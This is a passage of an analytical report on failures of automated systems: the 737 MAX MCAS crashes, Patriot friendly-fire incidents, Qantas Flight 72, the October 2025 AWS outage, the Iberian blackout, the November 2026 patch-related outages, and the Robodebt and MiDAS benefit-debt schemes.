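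The same aircraft took off with a new crew on 29 October 2018. MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. The pilots did not cut power to the stabiliser motor, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The earlier flight had the same sensor fault and software, but somebody on board knew how to stop the stabiliser.

In their final report, Indonesian investigators blamed a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems (Euronews, 2019). They also criticised the lack of information for crews about how to respond to a failure (The Jakarta Post, *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash*, 2019).

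On 10 March 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX began giving false readings soon after take-off. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing all 157 people on board. This crew did use the cutout switches, which turned off the stabiliser's motor. But with the stabiliser out of position, the force of the air made the manual wheel hard to turn, and the pilots switched the motor back on to try to raise the nose, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*.

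Investigators disagree about the crew's part in the second crash. Ethiopia's final report, quoted in Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302*, gave one probable cause, the repeated nose-down commands from MCAS. The report did not examine the crew's actions, according to Flightradar24's *Ethiopian 302 final report*. AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report* explains that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) wanted the probable cause to include the pilots' inadequate use of electric trim and engine thrust. The NTSB also concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had broken off part of the sensor, and noted that Boeing had sent information about MCAS to all MAX operators four months before the crash.

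Both sides accept that a false reading set off MCAS, but they disagree about whether a better-prepared crew could have saved the aircraft. Even if the NTSB is right, the crash shows the weakness of relying on pilots as the main protection, because by then airlines knew about MCAS and had a procedure for stopping it.

### Four seconds and ten seconds

Boeing expected an unwanted MCAS activation to seem like a runaway stabiliser, a familiar fault in which the motor keeps moving the stabiliser by itself. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, assumed in its guidance that pilots would recognise this fault and respond within about four seconds.

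In 2012 Boeing simulated an unwanted activation with two of its own test pilots. One pilot, with help from a colleague, reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic" because the pilot could no longer stop the aircraft from going too fast. In certification, a catastrophic failure is one that regulators expect to kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft. Under FAA guidance, no single fault should be able to cause one.

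Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, which helped to put the failure in the less severe "major" category, according to Aviation Week. That rating was too low to require a second sensor. Boeing did not repeat its safety assessment after it expanded MCAS in 2016.

Two simulator results cannot show how often airline pilots would respond too slowly. But the pilot who responded slowly in Boeing's simulator was a professional test pilot, and the slow response meant losing the aircraft. Boeing's tests also left out many of the effects of a failed sensor. On the Lion Air flight, the false reading made the control column shake to warn of a stall and caused the instruments to display the wrong speed and altitude. The NTSB found that Boeing had not tested how these warnings together would affect pilots, who had to decide which of several procedures to follow first. A separate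 review by aviation authorities from several countries found no studies to support the FAA's assumed response times.

The MCAS case is mixed evidence for claim (b), that narrow systems are easier to specify and test. MCAS was easy to test, but Boeing tested it as a separate function and missed the confusion that a sensor fault triggering MCAS would also cause elsewhere in the cockpit. MCAS followed its design on both flights, so the crashes came from a specification error.

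### Commercial pressure and a small function

Another explanation for the crashes is that Boeing and the FAA failed as organisations. Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. Requiring it could have cost Boeing up to $400 million on its Southwest Airlines contract alone, according to CBS News' *House panel blasts Boeing and FAA over fatal 737 Max crashes*.

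According to minutes of a 2013 meeting, Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". They planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing function that also moves the stabiliser. On 30 March 2016, hours after senior managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the more powerful version. The House committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot knew.

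Boeing recorded the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The committee found no sign that anyone reported it to the FAA, and no rule specifically required Boeing to do so. The MAX's chief project engineer approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

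Democratic staff wrote the committee's report without Republican staff. Boeing told the committee that it had not hidden MCAS, had repeatedly described it to regulators as new, and had let FAA staff observe the expanded version in flight tests. The minutes are good evidence that Boeing's staff wanted to avoid extra training and scrutiny, but weaker evidence of deliberate deception. The committee said that Boeing's intentions were difficult to know.

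Organisational factors explain why MCAS on the MAX lacked safeguards, but those safeguards still mattered. Boeing had already put a version of MCAS on its KC-46 military refuelling tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had less power to push the nose down. Pilots could switch it off by pulling back on the control column. Boeing built both versions for similar jobs, but a false sensor reading could do far more damage on the MAX.

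The small scope of MCAS may even have made matters worse, because it helped Boeing present the function as a minor addition. A small function is easier to check thoroughly, but people may decide that it needs less checking. The FAA and Boeing produced 88 "issue papers" on features of the MAX that needed special attention, and none dealt specifically with MCAS. The international review concluded that the FAA would probably have required one on MCAS if its engineers had fully understood the function. Such a paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the tail surface that pilots move with the control column.

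### What the redesign changed

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide in March 2019. In its response to Indonesia's final report, Boeing described new material for pilots and three software changes, each of which reduces either how often MCAS acts on a false reading or how much harm it can do.

| Before | After | What the change reduces |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS used one sensor per flight | Both sensors must agree | How often a false reading triggers MCAS |
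| It could activate repeatedly on a false reading | It activates only once | Number of harmful actions |
| Its movements could add up until they overpowered the pilots | Pilots can always override it with the control column | Damage per action and time to stop |
| Manuals and training left it out | Manuals and training explain it | Time to stop |

None of these changes makes MCAS narrower. It has the same single job as before.

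A rough calculation shows how much a second sensor helps. Suppose each sensor gives a false high reading on one flight in 100,000. A system that uses one sensor would act on a false reading that often. If the system acts only when both sensors read high, and they fail independently, it would act on false readings on one flight in 10 billion. But some causes, such as ice, might affect both sensors. If 1% of failures affect both, the rate is about one flight in 10 million. That is about 100 times rarer than with one sensor, but about 1,000 times more common than if the sensors failed independently.

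Comparing two sensors can show that they disagree, but not which one is wrong. MCAS can stay off when this happens, because the aircraft does not normally need it. A 2014 Boeing email classed an MCAS failure as minor if a warning alerted the pilots and major if it did not. Switching off is a poor solution for a system that people need in an emergency, such as missile defence.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq

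The American Patriot system tracks objects by radar and uses their flight paths to help identify them. MIT Technology Review explains that the system also exchanges coded signals with friendly aircraft, a method called identification friend or foe (IFF). A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but no reply could mean an enemy or a friendly aircraft with faulty equipment.

On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and shot it down, killing both crew members. The British investigation presumed a fault in the Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, according to an MIT thesis by McCarthy. It also found that the battery's inexperienced soldiers relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped them identify the aircraft,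 according to The Register (2004). On 2 April, Patriots shot down an American F/A-18, killing its pilot.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, identified three weaknesses. Identification friend or foe (IFF) had performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. Batteries received little information from other radars and command systems, so they could be "very much alone". Patriot also operated largely automatically, and its operators had learned to trust its software.

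In theory, Patriot had more than one source of information, but the second was unreliable and outside help often did not arrive. Having operators present could not make up for this, because a person who sees only the software's classification has no independent way to tell that it is wrong.

Even a small error rate was dangerous because so many friendly aircraft were flying. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions during the 30-day campaign, while Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy missiles. The batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, about one for every 20,000 missions, but those two made up 18% of the batteries' 11 engagements. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called that rate "unacceptable".

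The share of engagements that are mistakes depends on how many real targets there are:

**share of mistakes = friendly aircraft engaged ÷ (friendly aircraft engaged + enemy missiles engaged)**

If Iraq had fired 900 such missiles and the batteries had still shot down two friendly aircraft, the share would have been about 0.2%. A design that works acceptably in a heavy missile attack can perform badly when nearly everything in the sky is friendly. The same arithmetic applies to nuclear warning systems, where real attacks are even rarer.

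Patriot did its main job well. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. It considered automatic operation suitable for heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to this campaign. It recommended repairing IFF, sharing more information between systems, creating safe corridors for returning aircraft, and giving operators more control.

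More human control can make missile defence too slow. An operator who needs a minute to confirm a target might avoid shooting down a friendly aircraft but let a missile through. The missile that Patriot missed in 1991 killed 28 soldiers, so failing to fire can be even deadlier than firing at the wrong target. Better information is more useful than delay alone because it reduces both errors.

### Three sensors on Qantas Flight 72

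On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when its computers suddenly pushed the nose down. The movement threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. The crew regained control, dealt with a second, weaker drop less than three minutes later, and landed at Learmonth in Western Australia about 50 minutes after the first drop.

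The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) traces the cause to one of three units that supplied flight data to the computers. The unit probably attached the value of one measurement to the label of another, and so reported brief, false spikes in the angle of attack. The other two units worked normally.

The computers normally used the average of the first two angle readings and compared them with the third. If one of the first two differed too much from the median of all three, the computers kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds. They then accepted the next two readings without comparing them with the third. The computers could therefore accept a false spike if it was present exactly 1.2 seconds after an earlier spike began.

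Before the first drop, the true angle of attack was about 2.3 degrees and the false reading was 50.6. Their average was about 26 degrees, high enough for the computers to act as though the aircraft might stall. If the computers had used the median of the three readings, about 2.3 degrees, the aircraft would have flown on normally. Airbus used the median for most other measurements, but not for this one, because of where the three sensors were on the aircraft.

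Redundancy still prevented most of the possible harm. The computers filtered out almost all the false spikes on the flight. In 2006 the same unit had produced false data for about 30 minutes on another flight, with no reported effect on the aircraft's path. Flight 72 was the only known case of this failure in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340.

Once the computers had accepted false data, the extra sensors could not help, and the outcome depended on what the computers could command in response. Two protective functions together moved the elevator by 10 degrees, close to the most they could command. The pilots could not control the aircraft's pitch for about 1.8 seconds, until the command ended. The aircraft lost 690 feet in this first drop. After a second drop, the computers' fault checks switched the aircraft to a mode that disabled one of the two functions.

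Altitude helped the Qantas crew, whereas both MAX aircraft crashed within minutes of take-off. But Airbus had also limited the two functions near the ground. One worked only at high speed with the landing gear and flaps retracted. Below 500 feet, the other acted only if a high angle-of-attack reading lasted at least two seconds, and the computers would reject a unit whose false reading lasted more than one second. When Airbus simulated the failure just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even if the crew did nothing. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau concluded that the fault was very unlikely to have destroyed the aircraft.

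A limit that keeps an aircraft flying may still allow a great deal of harm to the people in the cabin, as these limits did. At least 60 passengers were seated with their belts unfastened, and a command lasting less than two seconds caused serious injuries.

Airbus later redesigned how its computers handled angle-of-attack readings. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, other checks could also have prevented the failure or reduced its effect, such as rejecting impossible values or comparing the angle of attack with the aircraft's pitch. But Airbus's engineers would have had to see the need for these checks first, and their reviews, simulations and safety analysis had all missed the problem with spikes 1.2 seconds apart. A limit on how far the computers can move the elevator works whatever the cause of the false reading, so engineers do not have to foresee each way a sensor or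 its data could fail.

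## Coupling: the AWS outage of October 2025 and other infrastructure failures

Limits on what a system can command, like those on the Airbus, reduce the harm it does directly, but they help less when many other systems depend on its work. On the night of 19 October 2025, software that updates the internet addresses of a database at Amazon Web Services (AWS) deleted some of them by mistake. AWS rents computing power to other companies. Over the next 14 hours, call centres, log-ins and data analysis failed too. None of these involves keeping address records, but they were tightly coupled to the database, with too little slack to absorb its failure.

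### How the database lost its addresses

Computers find one another through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into the numerical addresses of machines. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, services like DynamoDB, the database that failed, have hundreds of thousands of DNS records in each region. The records have to change whenever AWS adds a machine or one breaks, so software updates them.

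The software has two parts. The Planner monitors the load balancers, which share incoming requests among servers, and regularly writes a new plan for where each name should lead. The Enactor applies the plan. Three copies of the Enactor run independently in separate groups of data centres, so that the others can continue if one fails. On 19 October, two of them interfered with each other:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied and began updating the records. It made this check only once, at the start.
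2. Unusual delays forced it to retry several updates. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer plans.
3. A second Enactor quickly applied one of the newer plans to every record. It then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
4. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main record for Northern Virginia and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check was out of date by then.
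5. The clean-up deleted the old plan because of its age, although the plan was now in use. This removed every address from the record.

The deletion also prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so people had to repair the system by hand.

Programmers call this a race condition, an error that appears only when operations overlap in a particular order. It was an implementation error, and it complicates claim (b), that narrow systems are easier to specify and test. The requirement that an old plan should never replace a newer one is easy to state, but to catch the error, a test would have had to combine a slow Enactor, a fast one and a clean-up at the wrong moment. Checking the plan's age at every update would have prevented the fourth step, and a ban on deleting a plan in use would have prevented the fifth.

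The race condition could happen only because AWS ran more than one Enactor, which it did so that others could take over if one failed.

### Eleven more hours

The addresses disappeared at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers traced the problem to DNS within 50 minutes and had restored all the records by 2:25 a.m. Other services took much longer to recover.

| What failed | From | Until | Main reason |
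|---|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB | 11:48 p.m. | 2:40 a.m. | Its main record contained no addresses |
| Starting new servers | 11:48 p.m. | 1:50 p.m. | AWS lost track of its machines, and then backlogs built up |
| Network load balancers | 5:30 a.m. | 2:09 p.m. | Health checks failed on healthy machines |
| Some data warehouses | 11:47 p.m. | 4:05 a.m. on 21 October | Software tried to replace their servers but could not start new ones |

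AWS tracks its physical machines through leases. A management program checks each machine every few minutes, and AWS will not start a new server on a machine without a current lease. The checks needed DynamoDB, so leases began to expire when DynamoDB became unreachable. Servers already running continued as normal.

When DynamoDB returned, the program tried to renew leases across the whole fleet. There were so many that its attempts timed out before they finished, and it queued new ones. AWS calls the result "congestive collapse".

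As a hypothetical example, suppose 90,000 machines need their leases renewed, the program handles 100 attempts a second, and each attempt expires after five minutes. The program renews 30,000 leases in time, and the other 60,000 attempts expire. If it still processes the expired attempts, that takes another ten minutes. By then the machines' new attempts have expired too, so the program runs at full speed without renewing any leases.

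AWS had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 a.m. engineers restricted new work and began restarting some of the machines that ran the program, which cleared their queues. By 5:28 a.m. every lease was back. But a second program, which sends network settings to new servers, had built up a large backlog, so for several hours new servers could start but had no working network connection.

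### Safety checks that removed healthy machines

The missing network settings then caused false alarms in a safety system. AWS's network load balancers depend on automatic health checks, which take a machine out of service if it does not respond properly. The checking system put new servers to work before their settings had arrived, so some checks failed even though the machines being checked were healthy. As the results alternated between failure and success, the system repeatedly removed machines from service and restored them.

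This increased the load on the checking system and delayed its checks. The delays triggered another safeguard, which directs traffic away from a whole group of data centres when that group appears to be failing. Some applications then had too few machines left for their traffic. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m., and at 9:36 engineers turned off the automatic redirection. The healthy machines returned to service and the connection errors stopped.

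Removing a machine that fails its health check is sensible if the machine is broken and the others can take over its work, but harmful if the check wrongly fails many machines at once. The design assumed that a failed check meant a bad machine, which was a specification error.

AWS's customer support site failed in a similar way. It switched to another region as planned, but a system there that supplied account information returned invalid responses. AWS had designed the site to bypass that system if its responses failed, but had not allowed for invalid ones, so the site locked out legitimate customers.

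Redundancy limited the damage for some customers. Those who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use them, although updates to and from Virginia lagged. AWS's long record of reliability is also relevant to how dangerous its automation is. InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* quotes a consultant who put availability at 99.84% over the year to 25 October 2025 and 99.95% over five years. These figures imply about 14 hours of downtime in the last year and 22 hours over all five, so nearly two-thirds of the downtime came in the final year. Average reliability is a poor guide to how bad the worst day can be when so many services can fail together.

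### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all electricity from the grid, cutting off more than 50 million people. It was Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes a chain of automatic disconnections that the grid's voltage controls were too weak or too slow to stop, and identifies no single cause.

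Grid operators control voltage partly through reactive power, energy that flows back and forth between the grid and connected equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, while power lines carrying little current tend to raise it.

In the half hour before the blackout, voltage and power flows on the grid swung in two episodes. Operators reduced the swings by reconnecting power lines and cutting exports to France. Both measures left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage, though it was still within limits.

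From 12:32 the voltage rose further. Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so when their output fell, they absorbed less, just as the grid needed them to absorb more. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that Spanish rules at the time required this fixed proportion. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) adds that the plants could have helped control voltage, and that Spain's grid operator was waiting for approval to change the rules.

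At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected automatically because of high voltage, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation. Another 727 megawatts disconnected at 12:33:16, and 928 more over the next two seconds. Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power and left nearby lines more lightly loaded. Both effects raised the voltage for other plants, which then disconnected too. Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid 22 seconds after the Granada transformer disconnected.

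Plants disconnect at high voltage to protect their equipment, but many did so too early. Digital Substation reports that at least ten disconnections broke the applicable rules. Some plants disconnected instantly, without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Spain's rules also left little margin between normal grid voltage and the level at which plants could disconnect. The main grid was allowed to reach 435 kilovolts, above the usual European limit of 420, while plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age.

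Stricter settings might have slowed the cascade, but there is better evidence for stronger voltage control. In the panel's simulations, more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Several conventional power stations had provided less voltage control than the rules required. Spain also had shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, but staff had to connect them manually. About 42% of their capacity was disconnected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect it.

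The last automatic defence was load shedding, which cuts off customers when generation falls short. It worked as designed, but it was not meant for an emergency involving high voltage. Bialek (2026) explains in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* that cutting off customers removed equipment that absorbed reactive power, which raised the voltage further. Investigators found that blocking load shedding would not have prevented the blackout.

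Automatic disconnection also protected the rest of Europe. At 12:33:21, devices on the French border cut the alternating-current lines to Spain, which separated the failing grid from a healthy one, and the disturbance spread no further. Disconnecting a plant within Spain, by contrast, had raised the voltage for its neighbours. Portugal had no such protection and lost power along with Spain, although none of its plants had disconnected before 12:33:18.

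Power returned within about 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. Officials reported eight deaths, half of them from causes such as carbon monoxide poisoning or fires when people improvised light, heat or power. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, compared recorded deaths with the number expected from earlier years. They estimated 167 extra deaths in Spain (plausible range 28 to 300) on the day of the blackout and the two days after it, mostly among women aged 85 and over.

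The study found no clear increase in deaths in Portugal, or in Spain over the full week. One possible reason is that some very frail people died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have. The study covers only one event and had no data on causes of death, so its estimate of total deaths is much less certain than the eight reported deaths. Still, it suggests that the official count missed most of the people the blackout harmed.

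### Limiting the rate of change

After the outage, AWS turned off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It also planned two limits on how fast its automation could make changes. One would cap how much capacity a load balancer can remove when failed health checks cause it to shift traffic away from a group of data centres. The other would limit new work sent to the program that distributes network settings, based on the length of that program's queue.

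A limit on removals gives people time to find out whether the health checks are right:

**time before a shortage = spare machines ÷ machines removed per minute**

Suppose a service has 100 machines and needs 60, and a faulty check wrongly marks 90 as failed. If the software can remove any number of machines at once, the service fails almost immediately. If it can remove only one a minute, the shortage begins after 40 minutes. AWS's engineers took 2 hours and 44 minutes from detecting their problem to turning off the automatic redirection, so in this example they would still have been too late. At one machine every five minutes, the shortage would begin after 3 hours and 20 minutes, and they would have had enough time.

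When the check is right, the limit delays the removal of broken machines. If 30 machines are broken, removing one every five minutes takes two and a half hours, and requests keep going to broken machines in the meantime. Requiring the software to keep a minimum number of machines in service avoids some of this delay, but engineers have to know how many the service needs.

The grid panel also recommended smoothing sudden rises and falls in a plant's output. But it wanted some responses to be faster, and recommended connecting shunt reactors automatically, as France already does with about half of its own, according to Bialek. Slowing the actions that disturb other systems gives people time to respond, but a general rule that automation should act slowly would be a mistake, because a correction may be needed within seconds.

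### The American outages of November 2026

In November 2026, outages hit American institutions within days of one another. Officials found no sign of a coordinated attack. Several officials and bank executives linked the failures to security patches, which are updates that repair flaws attackers could exploit. AI had been finding such flaws much faster than before. If this explanation is right, AI did its assigned job correctly and still helped to cause failures, because organisations had to change systems that many others depended on.

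There is good evidence that the number of patches had grown. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. A security executive quoted in the article said that emergency patches often went into essential systems within hours, without full testing. Forlini's *'A failure of implementation'* (2026) reports that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to repair flaws found by Mythos, an Anthropic AI model.

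Even very reliable patches could cause more failures at this rate. Suppose each patch has a one in 1,000 chance of causing an outage, independently of the others. The chance of at least one outage in a month is then about 6% with 60 patches and about 70% with 1,200.

The evidence that patches caused these particular outages is weaker. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked badly applied patches to the failures at banks and the National Security Agency (NSA). Slashdot's *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages* (2026) quotes a Washington Sun report, based on three sources, that bank executives and the NSA told members of Congress the same. *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) shows that the organisations' public explanations differ.

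| Organisation | What happened | Public explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Email failed worldwide for most of a day | A defect introduced in July, a surge in traffic, and nearly 14% of capacity already offline |
| FAA | All US airports halted departures | Two sites flooded the network with data; a contractor had been installing a router at one of them |
| JPMorgan Chase | Online banking slowed at several large banks | A "software bug" |
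| NSA | A classified internal network went offline | Routine maintenance |

Microsoft's account is the most detailed, and it does not fit the patch explanation well. The defect came from a fix installed four months before the outage, and it caused the outage only in combination with high traffic and missing capacity. At the worst point, more than 80% of the affected servers stopped responding. Microsoft's tests had missed the defect, partly because they focused on weaker hardware. A Microsoft executive said that AI tools had not caused the outage.

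The FAA's failure is a clearer example of coupling. ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the work in Arkansas was meant to replace old copper wire with fibre-optic cable. Data from the site overwhelmed an older system, and the disturbance reached 17 of the FAA's 22 centres that control aircraft between airports. Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,462 flights after the halt, though the FAA says the halt did not directly cause all of them. The FAA later turned off the same function on more than 60 other routers and paused new installations. Its initial findings point to network equipment, with no sign that a security patch or an AI system was at fault.

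These outages support the view that coupling can spread harm from an ordinary change even when no AI agent malfunctions. Microsoft and JPMorgan both reported defects, so the outages do not show that coupling can spread harm when every part works. NSA maintenance could have included patching, so the agency's public explanation does not contradict the three sources. By late November no federal agency had published a joint account of the outages. The federal board that reviewed major cyber incidents had had no members since January 2025, and none of its three completed reviews had covered an accidental outage.

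Organisations could install patches more gradually, but this gives attackers longer to exploit the flaws. To reduce that risk, an organisation could immediately patch the flaws that attackers are known to have exploited and test most other patches for longer. The Straits Times cites a security researcher's count of 100,000 software flaws made public in 2026, of which attackers were known to have exploited 1,363, or about 1.4%. The organisation would sometimes choose wrongly, because attackers may start exploiting a flaw while it is still testing the patch.

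## Harm without speed: automated benefit debts in Australia and Michigan

Automated systems can cause great harm without speed or tight coupling. The Iberian grid failed in under a minute, too fast for anyone to step in, but automated benefit systems in Australia and Michigan sent people demands for money and allowed weeks or months for a reply. One person's debt did not cause another's, and officials could have switched the systems off on any day. Yet the Australian scheme, Robodebt, ran for more than four years and raised unlawful debts against about 433,000 people.

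The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) gives the fullest account of Robodebt. *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (Tasmanian Times, 2023) reprints the overview of the commission's report, and *Summary of the report* (Attorney-General's Department) covers the later chapters.

### Dividing a year into fortnights

In Australia, a person's benefit for a fortnight depends on what they earn in that fortnight. Recipients reported these earnings to the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, while employers reported yearly pay to the tax office. For years, the department had compared the two sets of figures. If they differed, a compliance officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked employers for details. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to reveal a large overpayment.

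Under Robodebt, which began in July 2015, benefit recipients had to disprove an alleged debt. If they did not reply, or could not show what they had earned, the department spread the income their employer had reported evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole financial year. It then demanded repayment of any benefit they would not have been entitled to on that averaged income, and could add a 10% penalty.

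Suppose someone earns A$26,000 from July to December, or A$2,000 a fortnight, then loses the job and rightly claims benefits from January to June. Averaging spreads the pay over 26 fortnights and shows A$1,000 in each, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing. Assume, for simplicity, that recipients can earn A$200 a fortnight before their benefit falls, and then lose 50 cents for each further dollar:

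**false debt = 13 fortnights × 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$200) = A$5,200**

The penalty would bring this to A$5,720, although the person owes nothing.

The yearly figure was correct, unlike the sensor readings on the 737 MAX. But someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight, claimed benefits from January and reported no income would have the same yearly total and really would owe A$5,200. No program could distinguish these two people using only the total. Averaging would have worked if the employer had stated that the job ended in December, but employers did not have to be that precise. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, in The Conversation, points out that students were especially likely to get false debts because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

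Averaging incomes was a specification error, since the software did what its designers intended. Because of implementation errors, it also sometimes deleted income that people had declared, or counted the same earnings twice when an employer's name did not match.

The department tested the method in 2014, before the scheme began. Just over 95% of the debts it calculated by averaging differed from the amounts that staff calculated by hand. Averaging therefore rarely gave the right amount, though this figure does not show how large the differences were or whom they favoured. Claim (b), that narrow systems are easier to specify and test, holds here as far as testing goes, because the test revealed the problem, but the department went ahead with the scheme despite the result.

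In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of recipients did not reply to the letters. Some had moved since they last claimed benefits. Others no longer had their payslips, which the department's website had told them to keep for only six months, while the debts went back as far as five years. The department also left its compliance team's phone number out of the letters, to make people respond online. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, which was 76% of the people whose cases the online system had handled.

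### What the debts cost

The government asserted at least A$1.763 billion of unlawful debts, or about A$4,100 per person, and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 people, according to the judgment that approved the latest class action settlement, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026).

The government has since refunded or cancelled the debts. It also paid about A$112 million under a first settlement and will pay another A$475 million under the new one. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Australia's attorney-general, Rowland, said the new settlement would be the largest class action settlement in the country's history. Services Australia expects fixed payments to arrive between October 2026 and March 2027, according to its *New robodebt class action settlement*. People who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028,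 about 13 years after the scheme began.

The harm was more than financial. The mothers of two young men who had received debts under the scheme told the Royal Commission that their sons had died by suicide. The Commission was confident there had been other such deaths, but nobody has a reliable count.

The scheme also failed to save the A$4.8 billion the government expected. It saved an estimated A$406 million and cost A$971 million to run and unwind, a net loss of A$565 million.

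### Five years of warnings

Officials had many opportunities to stop the scheme.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, advised that averaging might not comply with it | The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | News reports and welfare groups described false debts | Human Services paused the online system, then restarted it with changes |
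| March 2017 | A tribunal ruled that averaging could not prove a debt | Human Services did not appeal, and kept using averaging |
| August 2018 | A private law firm's draft advice said the method was not permissible | Nobody finalised the advice or acted on it |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers found no basis for it in law | Human Services took five months to ask the Solicitor-General for an opinion |
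| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General agreed that averaging alone could not establish a debt | The government ended the practice eight weeks later |

The pause in 2017 shows that people could stop the system when they wanted to. The scheme asserted about A$1.1 million of debts a day on average, or A$13 per second, so every month of delay added roughly A$34 million. At that pace, the scheme would have added relatively little debt during a week's investigation. Officials had the time and information to act, but chose to continue the scheme.

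### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS to look for fraud in benefit claims. Former recipients sued over its findings, alleging that MiDAS started an automated process that could disqualify people from benefits and penalise them without proper notice or a hearing (*Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency*, Michigan Supreme Court, 2022).

In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he had committed fraud and owed $19,910, including penalties and interest. He protested on time, but a hearing office sent his case back to the agency, which seized his tax refund the following June. In September 2015, almost ten months after its first notice, the agency accepted that he had done nothing wrong. Another recipient, Teddy Broe, missed the deadline to protest because the agency had sent its notices to an online account he no longer used. He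 faced a bill of more than $8,000, and the agency took nearly 16 months to reverse its decision. It returned the money it had seized from both men.

News reports often give MiDAS an error rate of 93%. According to the Associated Press (2017), that figure comes from a review of cases the computer system had decided, so it does not cover all of Michigan's fraud findings. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), published by the Michigan agency, describes a review of about 28,000 fraud cases from 2013 to 2015. The agency had reversed 47.5% of the cases it had examined in 2017 and confirmed the rest. If that rate held for all 28,000, about 13,300 findings would have been wrong.

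Staff may have helped decide more of the cases in the second group, which could explain the gap between the two rates. If so, their involvement reduced errors substantially but still left nearly half the findings wrong. Both rates come from the agency's own reviews, and neither includes people who were entitled to benefits but gave up claiming them.

Michigan Public (2016) reported that a state fund for penalties and interest had grown from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million, and that legislators had taken $10 million from it to help balance the budget. Some of this growth may predate MiDAS or come from actual fraud. The fund still gave the state a financial reason not to look for mistakes, although this does not prove that anyone ignored them on purpose.

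Later, MiDAS also made errors that disadvantaged the state. Michigan Capitol Confidential reported that state auditors found the agency had programmed it incorrectly and set penalties too low about half the time, and that the state may have missed out on $840 million as a result.

### Authority, one rule and weak appeals

These systems did so much harm at low speed partly because governments have unusual authority over the people they pay. A company that sends a false bill usually has to persuade a court before it can take the money. Australia could deduct a debt from someone's future benefits, keep their tax refund or take money from their bank account. From 2017 it could also stop some debtors from leaving the country. Michigan seized wages and tax refunds.

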